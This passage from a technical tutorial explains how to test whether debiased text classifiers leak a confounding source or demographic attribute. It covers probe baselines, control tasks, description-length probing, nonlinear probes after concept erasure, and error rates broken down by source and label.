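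In step 2, documents by the same author should stay on the same side of the split. PAN16 has only 436 users, so a probe trained on some of a user's tweets could learn to identify that user and correctly predict the gender label of their other tweets without learning anything general about gender. The confidence interval should also treat authors, not documents, as the independent units.

Step 3 uses several kinds of probe because one kind can fail completely where another succeeds. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report an example in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. After they applied a simplified version of their erasure method, multilayer networks could predict the attribute only at chance level, but an SVM was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as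 the SVM, which showed that they had previously failed to learn information that was still there.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) altered a language model's internal states to make its output less toxic, using a method that matches the means and covariances of two groups. From the altered states, new probes could still tell whether the original prompt was toxic 71.3% of the time. After the researchers applied the exact inverse of the alteration, probes were right 84.9% of the time. Because the alteration was invertible, it destroyed no information, so the whole 13.6-point difference came from how easily the probes could learn.

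Taking the best of many probes creates a bias in the other direction. If ten probes guess at random on 1,000 test documents and their errors are independent, the best will score about 52.4% on average. Choosing the probe on the validation set and testing only that one avoids this bias.

The comparisons in step 6 show how much debiasing contributed. On a set of short biographies, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that a probe could predict gender from BERT with an F1 of 99.2. Ordinary training to predict occupation lowered this to 62.3, and debiasing then lowered it only slightly more, to 57.1. On DIAL, ordinary training on sentiment raised the F1 for race from 74.3 to 81.7, and debiasing then lowered it to 58.2. Comparing the debiased model with the original BERT would overstate the effect of debiasing in the first case and understate it in the second.

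The raw-text classifier shows whether the confounder can be predicted from the original text, but its accuracy isn't a strict upper limit for the probe. Elazar and Goldberg's network predicted race from the text with 83.9% accuracy, while a probe trained on representations from DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, reached 84.7%.

### What score a source-free classifier would give

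Random guessing is the wrong baseline for a probe when sources and labels are correlated. In the invented corpus, classifier C uses only content, yet it labels 82% of source A's articles as satire and only 18% of source B's. A probe given only C's predictions can therefore identify the source 82% of the time by predicting "A" for satire and "B" for news.

More generally, suppose there are two sources of equal size, a share $q$ of the documents is in the aligned cells, and the classifier has accuracy $a$ in every cell. Its predictions reveal the source with accuracy

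$$r = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

For C, $q = a = 0.9$, which gives $r = 0.82$. A perfect classifier would reveal the source 90% of the time. Damaging the classifier lowers $r$, so anyone who compares the probe's accuracy with a fixed 50% baseline will mistake damage for successful debiasing.

If $q = 1/2$, then $r = 1/2$ whatever the value of $a$, which is the reason for balancing the sources within each label. In the invented test set, this means keeping 50 articles from each cell. C then labels 50 of A's 100 articles and 50 of B's 100 as satire, so its predictions contain no information about the source. However, balancing makes the test set much smaller. With 200 articles the 95% margin of error is about seven points, compared with three for 1,000, so it's worth collecting extra documents for the conflicting cells.

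The probe's training data need the same balance as its test data. A probe trained on the original proportions would learn to infer the source from the label, because that works nine times in ten. On balanced test data, this is right only half the time, and it can mask weaker but real traces of the source. If only the training data are balanced, using the label doesn't help the probe during training, but any accidental tendency to do so will raise its score on the unbalanced test set.

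Elazar and Goldberg followed this rule. They trained encoders on skewed data, in which 80% of positive tweets came from one racial group and 80% of negative tweets came from the other, but kept the attacker's training and test data balanced. Without an adversary, skewing the encoder's data raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 64.5% to 73.5%, so the encoder picked up more about race when race helped predict sentiment. The standard adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy to 60.6%, and an ensemble of five lowered it to 58.6%. All the other variations that trained successfully did worse than the standard adversary.

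The formula may also explain a result from Akbari and colleagues. Their method, Obliviator, changes a representation step by step until it has almost no measurable statistical dependence on the attribute. They applied it to a set of tweets in which 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets were in Standard American English. By the time the probe's accuracy on race had dropped to 55%, sentiment accuracy had fallen from 72.4% to 57.8%. On balanced tweets, sentiment accuracy had fallen only from 75.4% to 74.5%.

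Akbari and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. But with $q = 0.8$, holding $r$ to 55% limits sentiment accuracy to 58.3% if the errors fall evenly across the cells. For a 70% skew, the limit is 62.5%, close to the 62.8% they measured. This suggests that they tested their probes on skewed tweets, where hiding race to that degree would require losing most of the information about sentiment.

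When every source has only one label, balancing is impossible. With two sources, $q = 1$ and $r = a$, so a classifier reveals the source exactly as often as it gets the label right. With any number of sources, every representation $R$ carries at least as much information about the source $S$ as about the label $Y$:

$$I(R; S) \geq I(R; Y)$$

In McHardy and colleagues' satire corpus, a probe could still test whether an encoder distinguishes between sites within the four news sites or within the eleven satirical ones. But it couldn't separate satire itself from the other traits the satirical sites share as publications.

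A linear probe trained on all the articles together can also miss source information that is linearly recoverable within each task label. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is +1 for A's satire and B's news, and −1 for A's news and B's satire. In the balanced pool, the coordinate averages zero for both sources, so a linear probe cannot use it to identify the source. Among satirical articles alone, it identifies the source perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes between erasing linear traces from the data as a whole and erasing them within each task label. Training a separate probe for each label catches both kinds of trace.

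### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because of what it has learned itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this concern about probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector, since such a probe might just memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. They proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with meaningless answers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to create this task by assigning a random tag to each word in the vocabulary, then relabelling the whole corpus with those tags. A probe can learn the tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

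This control doesn't carry over directly to documents, because documents, unlike words, rarely recur. If every document gets its own random source, no probe can predict the random sources of unseen documents better than chance, so subtracting the control score adds nothing. The control becomes useful when something recurs, such as authors. Assigning each author a random source and testing the probe on other articles by the same authors would show how well it can do by recognising individual authors.

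*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses another control that suits confounded documents better. Its probes predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will solve a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the outcomes among states at the same position and trains the same kind of probe on the shuffled outcomes. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

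For a text classifier, the equivalent is to shuffle the sources among documents with the same label. This preserves the correlation between source and label but breaks every other link between source and text. The control probe's accuracy then estimates the right baseline for unbalanced data. This baseline is 82% if the probe's only input is C's predictions, and up to 90% if the representation reveals the true label. The method doesn't discard any documents. However, accuracy is not very sensitive here. When nine in ten documents with a given label come from source A, a trace of source B must outweigh those odds before the probe predicts B. AUROC or the probe's average loss will reveal weaker traces.

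*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language, because they give a word the same tag every time, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting a language model reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random tags. A representation that identifies the word contains most of what a probe needs to look up the tag.

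Low selectivity is also less worrying in a test for leakage than in linguistics. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them when studying how a model organises grammar. After debiasing, the question is whether any classifier can recover the source. If a multilayer probe can do so on unseen documents by unseen authors, with sources balanced within labels, the debiased model still leaks the source, even if the probe is very flexible.

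### Description length

Two encoders might both allow a probe to reach 70% accuracy, one after 200 training documents and the other after 20,000. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, does. It measures how many bits it would take to send someone the source of every document if they already had the representations. One version, the online code, works as follows:

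1. Send the sources of a small first block of documents without using the representations. With $K$ possible sources, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Train a probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. If the probe gave the true source a probability $p$, sending it costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
3. Add the new block to the training data, retrain the probe, and continue to the end.

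With $B$ blocks, the total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{B-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{sources in block } i+1)$$

where $n_1$ is the size of the first block and $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A source that is easy to learn gives a short code. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues retrained their probe at eleven points, from 0.1% of the data up to all of it.

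Description length can reveal differences that accuracy or F1 misses. On one of their dialogue datasets, a probe for gender had an F1 of 72.3 on the original BERT and 70.2 after ordinary training on sentiment. The description length rose from 192.4 to 311.9, so gender had become much harder to extract even though the F1 scores were close.

Longer codes aren't always a sign of better debiasing, though. Saillenfest and Lemberger report description lengths for race on a version of DIAL with 176,000 tweets, half from each group. Guessing without the representations would take one bit per label, or at most 176 kilobits in total. The code took 136 kilobits with the original representations and between 309 and 336 after erasure by various methods. A code can only be that long if the probe makes many confident mistakes. Once the code is longer than guessing would require, further increases may reflect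 the probe's overconfidence more than any loss of information. It helps to report the length as a fraction of the length for guessing.

Description length and accuracy can also rank methods differently, so reporting only one can hide a disagreement. On biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method LEOPARD left a probe with 54.1% accuracy on gender, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. An earlier method, FaRM, left it with 58.8%. But the description length was greater for FaRM, at 236.9 kilobits against 193.5, so by that measure FaRM removed gender more effectively.

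### What nonlinear probes recover after erasure

Some erasure methods make linear probes useless as a test. LEACE reduces a representation's covariance with the confounder to zero, which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the confounder with a lower average loss than one that gives the same prediction for every document. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove source information from document embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts, so that comparisons between documents depend less on their source. A linear probe that performs at baseline after LEACE confirms that the software works and that the edit carries over to new documents, but it provides no evidence about whether a nonlinear probe could still recover the confounder.

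For example, suppose one coordinate is 0 for every document from source B. For source A, it is 1 in nine documents out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both sources average zero, so the coordinate's covariance with the source is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, gives the coordinate no weight. But a decision tree with a single split at 0.5 identifies 95% of the documents correctly if the sources are equally common, and a second split identifies the rest. Ranking documents by the raw coordinate also gives an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that equal group means prevent linear probes from achieving low average loss, but a linear score may still be useful for ranking.

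LEOPARD is meant to close this gap by matching the whole distribution of representations across groups. Its stronger version applies LEACE first, then searches for a projection that removes the remaining differences. The number of dimensions kept controls the trade-off between removing the confounder and preserving information needed for the task. For BERT representations of biographies, keeping 50 of the 768 dimensions lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 54.1%, but also lowered accuracy on occupation from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on occupation.

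Saillenfest and Lemberger used standard multilayer networks as probes and averaged their accuracy over five runs. Akbari and colleagues used a harsher test, taking the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with a multilayer network and seven with an SVM under different settings. Both groups tested an erasure method called KRaM on the same kind of BERT representations of biographies. The averaged networks predicted gender 2.9 points more accurately than guessing. The ten-run maximum was at least 8 points above guessing, since that was the gap for the best of the older methods, which included KRaM. The two groups ran KRaM separately and may have used different settings, but the stronger probes probably explain much of the increase.

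The gaps were larger for BERT models that had first been trained on the task in the ordinary way. Akbari and colleagues found that after the best older method, probes still recovered race at 12 points above chance on the mention task and 13 on the sentiment task, and gender at 14 points above chance in biographies. The methods they compared included the adversarial scrubber of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who had found probe results much closer to chance on several datasets in their own tests. Obliviator brought the probes down to about chance. Akbari and colleagues also trained a network with five hidden layers on Obliviator's output and found that it could barely fit its training data, a result that poor generalisation cannot easily explain.

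The method of Simai and colleagues, from October 2026, trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a representation and then reconstruct it. The second network receives the attribute separately, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence. On biographies, at a gender accuracy of around 56%, the method preserved about 74% accuracy on occupation, compared with 61% for the better version of Obliviator. Simai and colleagues then attacked the compressed representations with three other kinds of probe:

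| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention task | Race, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner value | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Network with four hidden layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| SVM | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

Simai and colleagues based their main results on a five-layer network, the strongest probe in their initial search. On the mention task, though, they found a gap of about seven points with the simple nearest-neighbour method and less than three with the four-layer network. Their results are also somewhat optimistic because they trained each model with five seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off. An average over the seeds would show what to expect from a single run.

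Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe. They used a permutation test, which computes a measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute, then shuffles the attribute many times to see how large the measure gets by chance. They ran it on 20 separate samples at a 5% significance level, where about one false alarm is expected. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected race in the erased representations. With 5,000, it detected race in 13 samples for the mention task and 10 for the sentiment task, where the best of the three probes had beaten guessing by only one point. In the original BERT representations, it detected race every time, even with 1,000 tweets.

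The remaining dependence is therefore weak but not zero, and a study with only 1,000 test documents would have missed it. If labels and sources are correlated, the test, like a probe, needs to shuffle sources only among documents with the same label. Otherwise, a representation could fail merely because it predicts the label.

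## What a probe result does and does not show

Researchers usually try to reduce leakage because they want fairer or more robust predictions. The argument connecting the two is short:

1. The head computes each prediction $\hat{y}$ from the representation $R$ and nothing else.
2. $R$ is statistically independent of the source $S$, so documents from A and documents from B are equally likely to land in any given region of the representation space.
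3. The vectors that the head labels as satire form one such region. The head therefore labels equal shares of A's and B's documents as satire, and $\hat{y}$ is independent of $S$ too.

This argument is valid for any head, however complicated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives a version of it as the rationale for concept removal: a classifier can't use features that its representation doesn't contain. But the conclusion is narrower than it may seem.

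Independence depends on the documents as well as the encoder. For example, classifier C's predictions are independent of the source on the balanced version of the invented corpus but not on the original one. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equal shares for every classifier built on it and every distribution of documents. Unless all documents have the same representation, some document from A has a different representation from some document from B. A classifier could label those two documents differently, and its shares would then be unequal on a test set made up entirely of documents like them.

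Equal shares can also hide complete reliance. Suppose a classifier gets every article from A right and every article from B wrong. On balanced data it labels half of each source's articles as satire, so its predictions are independent of the source, yet changing an article's source would flip every one of them. Looking at each label separately exposes the problem, because among satirical articles the prediction now identifies the source perfectly. Independence within each label, written $R \perp S \mid Y$, supports a more useful conclusion, which is that the classifier has the same error rates for every source. (Even that doesn't strictly rule out reliance. A classifier could combine the source with a third feature, such as length, so that the effects cancel out on average.)

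Finding the source in the representation with a probe doesn't show whether the classifier's predictions depend on it. The representation may still contain the source even if the probe doesn't find it.

### Properties that a classifier encodes but doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on an ordinary sample of equal size.

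Probes detected tense about equally well in models whose task did not require it (78.4% to 82.8% accuracy) and in models whose task did (80.4% to 82.9%). Guessing would score 50%. The researchers ran the same comparison for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four encoders and three properties, probe accuracy was at most 2.6 points lower when the task did not require the property, and in two cases it was slightly higher.

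The control is imperfect because the rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. The experiment shows that you can't use a probe's accuracy to distinguish a model that might use tense from one that wouldn't benefit from it, but it doesn't show that the ordinary models ignored tense.

Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for one encoder trained on all of MNLI, which is still above chance. Accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense was useful for the model's task. A text classifier built on BERT may likewise contain information about the source from before it was trained on the task.

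They also made an artificial task in which a model decides whether two strings of letters start with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A recurrent model got every development example right, so the random "c" can't have been affecting its answers, but a new classifier could detect the "c" from the model's representations 90.3% of the time. Adversarial training against "c" made it easier to detect. At all six strengths tested, the adversary's accuracy never exceeded 49.4%, while the new classifier scored between 94.5% and 100%. The model still solved the task almost perfectly at every strength.

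Smaller representations encoded less task-irrelevant information without losing accuracy on the task, which suggests that models encode it partly because they have spare capacity.

A similar control is possible for a debiased text classifier when each source has documents with both labels. You can train a second classifier on documents from only one source, so that it can't learn a link between source and label, and then probe it for the source using documents from all the sources. If the probe does as well on this classifier as on the debiased one, its success on the debiased classifier is not evidence that the classifier relies on the source.

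Recent studies have also changed models' internal states and observed the effect on their output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into features and compared those used only by a probe with those used by both the probe and the model. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the internal states for the parts of the image containing objects, but altering those states had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, altering the states for the same parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

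How a probe is fitted can also affect which directions it finds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that linear probes trained without regularisation decoded their target along directions that the network didn't use, while probes trained with a penalty on large weights came much closer to the directions that did affect the output. So even when a probe is highly accurate, its weights don't reliably show where in the representation a classifier encodes information about the source.

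### Better predictions with more extractable bias

Leakage can even rise while predictions improve. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, using two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. In these datasets, certain surface patterns are correlated with certain labels. For example, negation words often appear in contradictions, and a hypothesis usually follows from the premise if the premise contains all of its words.

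The debiasing methods they tested are different from adversarial training. Each one uses a second, weaker model that learns the shortcut, then trains the main model to concentrate on examples that the shortcut gets wrong. One of them, debiased focal loss, minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives the correct label only 10%, the weight is 0.81. Nothing in this loss penalises the main model for encoding the shortcut.

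Mendelson and Belinkov debiased BERT in several such ways, with five random seeds each. They measured robustness on challenge sets where the shortcuts fail. In the relevant part of HANS, for instance, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. They then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut pattern, on equal numbers of examples with and without it. Their measure of how easy the pattern was to extract was compression, which is the code length for guessing divided by the probe's description length. A compression of 4 means the probe cut the code length to a quarter.

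The table gives results for some of the models trained on MNLI. An "overlap" hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order, and a "subsequence" hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise.

| Model | HANS accuracy, overlap | Compression, overlap | HANS accuracy, subsequence | Compression, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on MNLI | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary training | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
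| Confidence regularisation | 53.2 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| Product of experts | 65.3 | 4.0 | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 74.0 | 4.9 | 57.6 | 4.7 |

All eight debiased models beat ordinary training on HANS, but the patterns were also easier to extract from them. Strengthening the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 steadily increased compression. Judged by leakage alone, these methods would have seemed to backfire.

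Mendelson and Belinkov then correlated each model's compression with its gain on the challenge set:

| Pattern | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.36 | – |
| Subsequence | 0.67 | 0.63 | – |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. On SNLI, two of the debiased models improved on HANS even though their compression fell below that of ordinary training. The negative correlation arose because some models encoded negation more strongly without getting better at the hard examples. The results are good evidence that robustness and leakage can rise together, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

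One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise a bias to avoid relying on it. For example, a model that can tell when a hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words can check those cases more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad. When they probed the MNLI models for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, debiasing had only a slight effect, so the models weren't simply encoding more information of every kind.

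### Two encoders with the same adversary score

A probe can fail to find information that is there, as Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries did. Kumar and colleagues describe a subtler problem in their Theorem 3.3, where the adversary is exactly as accurate as it would be on an encoder free of the confounder, but the debiased classifier still uses the confounder.

Their picture has two dimensions, one for the task and one for the confounder. In terms of the invented publishers, suppose each article has a content score, positive for satire and negative for news, and a source score, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. The encoder reduces these to a single number. The head predicts satire if the number is positive, and the adversary also predicts the source from its sign. A clean encoder outputs the content score. A slanted encoder outputs 0.8 times the content score plus 0.6 times the source score.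 Take four equally large groups of articles:

| Articles | Content score | Source score | Clean encoder | Slanted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire from A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| News from B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Satire from B | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| News from A | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |

Both encoders give every satirical article a positive number and every news article a negative one, so the head is 100% accurate with either. Because the signs are the same, the adversary also makes the same predictions with either. It is right about the source for the first two groups and wrong for the last two, so its accuracy is 50%.

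The two encoders differ in their margin, the distance between the decision threshold and the closest article, which is 1 for the clean encoder and 1.4 for the slanted one. The hardest articles are in the first two rows, where the source agrees with the label, so using the source moves them away from the threshold. Training that favours a large margin will therefore favour the slanted encoder, but the classifier can then mislabel new articles. A mildly satirical piece with a content score of 0.5 gets 1.0 if it comes from A and −0.2 if it comes from B, so the classifier labels it news if it was published by B.

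A more flexible probe wouldn't show whether an encoder uses the source here. If it could use the size of the number as well as the sign, it would identify the source perfectly from both encoders, because B's satire happens to be more blatant than A's. It would therefore indicate leakage even in an encoder that doesn't use the source.

The theorem's first part generalises the example by showing that there is always an encoder that depends on the confounder, gives the adversary the same accuracy as the clean encoder, and has a larger task margin. The second part concerns the full training objective, which improves as the task loss falls and the adversary's loss rises. If the label and the confounder agree on the examples nearest the threshold, and the confounder's features predict the label strongly enough there, making the encoder depend slightly on the confounder improves this objective too.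 Adversarial training would then move away from the clean encoder even if it started there.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The underlying features are frozen, and they come in two separate blocks, one for the task and one for the confounder.
- Each block predicts its own label perfectly with a linear rule.
- The trainable part of the encoder, the head and the adversary are all linear, and training maximises the margin.
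- The confounder's features also separate the task labels on the examples nearest the threshold.

Real classifiers meet few of these conditions. A neural encoder changes all its features during training and usually mixes content and source in the same dimensions. The proof also reduces the representation to the one number that the head uses, whereas a real probe takes the whole vector as input and might detect the source elsewhere in it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the slant or the number of errors it will cause. But it does show that, even in a setting nearly ideal for debiasing, good features and a chance-level adversary don't guarantee a classifier that doesn't rely on the source.

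### What adversarial removal did in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on neural models without these assumptions. They trained a RoBERTa encoder jointly with a linear head and a linear adversary. On MNLI, the task was to detect contradictions and the confounder was the presence of negation words. They also reused two of Elazar and Goldberg's pairings, mentions with gender on the PAN16 tweets and sentiment with race on the DIAL tweets. They sampled 10,000 examples for each dataset and varied the share $q$ that followed the correlation. They tried adversaries of several strengths and kept the one that removed the confounder best.

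The spuriousness score used to judge the results compares a classifier's accuracy in the conflicting cells with that of a clean classifier, and is zero when the two are equal. On MNLI, the adversary lowered the score at every level of correlation, but the score remained well above zero. On the two tweet datasets, the adversary made no significant difference.

On MNLI, probe accuracy fell to about $q$ after adversarial training and stopped there. A representation containing only the true label would give an accuracy of $q$, which helps explain why nobody would notice that the classifier was still using negation, as the scores in the conflicting cells show. Balancing the probe's data might have exposed the remaining trace.

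Another experiment started with a clean classifier, trained on MNLI data in which negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, and then applied adversarial removal on data in which they were correlated. The classifier wasn't using negation, so there was nothing to remove, but its spuriousness score began to rise as soon as adversarial training started. The same thing happened on an artificial dataset where the task was to spot number words and the confounder was sentence length.

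Kumar and colleagues conclude that adversarial removal made a clean classifier use the confounder, negation. But the correlated data may account for much of this effect, because ordinary training on such data also produces classifiers that use negation. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the adversary failed to prevent a clean classifier from becoming reliant on the confounder. They recommend this experiment as a sanity check for any removal method. It is a good check, especially with a second run that continues ordinary training on the same data for comparison.

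### Does lower leakage go with fairer predictions?

These results leave open whether leakage is a useful rough guide in practice. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight training methods on two tasks. The first, Moji, is to predict the sentiment of the DIAL tweets. In training, 80% of the tweets follow a correlation between sentiment and dialect, while the test set is balanced. The second, Bios, is to predict which of 28 professions the person in an online biography has, and the attribute is gender.

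The fairness score is based on the gap between the two groups in the share of examples classified correctly, measured separately for each label. These gaps are combined as a root mean square and subtracted from 100%, so a classifier with no gap on any label scores 100. Leakage is the accuracy with which a neural network, called the attacker, predicts the group from the classifier's final representation.

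| Method | Moji fairness | Moji leakage | Bios fairness | Bios leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Three adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Resampling to equalise errors | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Gate | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive, all labels together | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within each label | 84.1 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

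The gate model is the clearest evidence that high leakage does not imply unfair predictions. It receives the attribute as an extra input, so leakage is 100% by design, and it trains on balanced data so that the attribute alone does not predict the label. Its predictions are about as fair as those of the adversarial model and more accurate on both tasks. Resampling also made predictions on Moji much fairer without reducing leakage.

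Shen and colleagues proposed the two contrastive methods, which train the encoder to mix the groups' representations. On Bios, the first method cut leakage by almost 22 points, more than any other method, but fairness fell slightly. Shen and colleagues suggest that contrastive training works less well with so many professions. When they cut the number to two, the first method's fairness was competitive again.

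One study reported a correlation between fair representations and fair predictions of 0.072 for Moji and −0.222 for Bios. These figures are less precise than they look, because each method had only five runs, and the researchers fitted normal distributions to the results and drew 20,000 artificial points from each group of methods. The underlying data cover only eight methods on two datasets, and one of the methods was included because it deliberately breaks the link. Adversarial training lowered leakage and improved fairness on both tasks, so the two can go together, but nobody could have ranked these methods by fairness from their leakage.

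Part of the mismatch between leakage and fairness follows from how they are defined. Shen and colleagues measured whether the groups have equal accuracy within each label, but independence over all documents guarantees only that the classifier assigns each label at the same rate in every group. A classifier that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B would have no leakage on balanced data and the worst possible fairness score.

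The attacker may also have missed some dialect information. On Moji, the first contrastive method left an average accuracy gap of 11.9 points. The skewed training data would tend to push the gaps for happy and sad tweets in opposite directions. If the gaps were opposite and equally large, guessing the dialect from the predicted sentiment alone would be right about 56% of the time, slightly more often than the attacker's 54.2%. Shen and colleagues describe their leakage figures as lower bounds.

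Studies of bias in pretrained language models have reached similar conclusions. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that bias in the representations and bias in later applications don't necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched metrics and noisy test data. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) found that a model's associations between groups and loaded terms can be independent of how well it performs for those groups.

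### Why leakage can matter anyway

All these objections concern using a probe to judge one classifier's predictions. Leakage may be a problem in itself when the confounder is private, as an author's race or gender may be, though a publisher's name rarely is. If a hospital shares vectors instead of clinical notes, a recipient can train any probe on them, so private information may leak even if the hospital's own classifier never used it. Shen and colleagues treat the recovery of an author's demographic details as a harm separate from unequal performance.

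Leakage also matters when someone will retrain the head or reuse the representation for another task. Suppose an encoder outputs C's satire score in one coordinate and the source in another, and the head gives the source no weight. A probe recovers the source every time, but the predictions are exactly C's. Now someone trains a new head on the same encoder, using the original, unbalanced corpus. The best head for that data would use both coordinates, and accuracy on conflicting articles would fall from 90% to the 66.4% calculated earlier. Testing the first head's errors would not have revealed this risk.

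Ravichander and colleagues make the same exception for representations that will be reused, where a probe can reveal what information is available regardless of how it got there. The models that Mendelson and Belinkov tested show the risk of such reuse. Their heads were less reliant on the shortcuts, but a new head trained on ordinary inference data could extract those shortcuts more easily than before debiasing.

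If others will reuse the representation, the probe should be at least as powerful as the heads they are likely to train. If those heads will all be linear, erasing linear traces of the confounder with a method like LEACE gives some protection. If someone may train a neural network on the representation, only nonlinear probes are informative. Testing a few new heads directly is useful but not enough. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) points out that even if one learner turns out to be fair, the information may still leak into a later decision.

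*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses a sound design for such a test. The task is to predict whether Stack Exchange answers are helpful, and the researchers erase attributes such as the author's gender or country from the representation. They train the same kind of classifier from scratch on each version of the representation, so differences in the results come from the erasure, not the classifier. They also include a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this changes the new classifier's errors as much as the targeted erasure does, the change probably comes from losing dimensions in general, not from erasing those attributes.

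## Breaking errors down by source and label

Counting errors separately for each source and label tests a classifier's predictions, whereas a probe examines its representation. The count requires only the predictions and a test set that records each document's source and true label.

### Four cells instead of one average

In the invented test set, let satire be the positive class. A source's true positive rate is the share of its satire that a classifier flags as satire, and its false positive rate is the share of its ordinary news that the classifier wrongly flags. M flags 441 of A's 450 satirical articles (98%) but only 20 of B's 50 (40%). It also flags 30 of A's 50 news articles (60%) and 9 of B's 450 (2%). All the figures in this table are percentages:

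| | S (source only) | C (content only) | M (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, satire from A | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Accuracy, news from A | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| Accuracy, satire from B | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| Accuracy, news from B | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100 and 0 | 90 and 90 | 98 and 40 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 100 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 60 and 2 |
| Accuracy in the worst cell | 0 | 90 | 40 |
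| Aligned accuracy minus conflicting accuracy | 100 | 0 | 58 |

This pattern appears only when you split the results by both source and label. M correctly classifies 461 of the 500 articles from each source, so splitting by source alone gives 92.2% accuracy for both A and B. Splitting by label alone also gives 92.2% for both labels.

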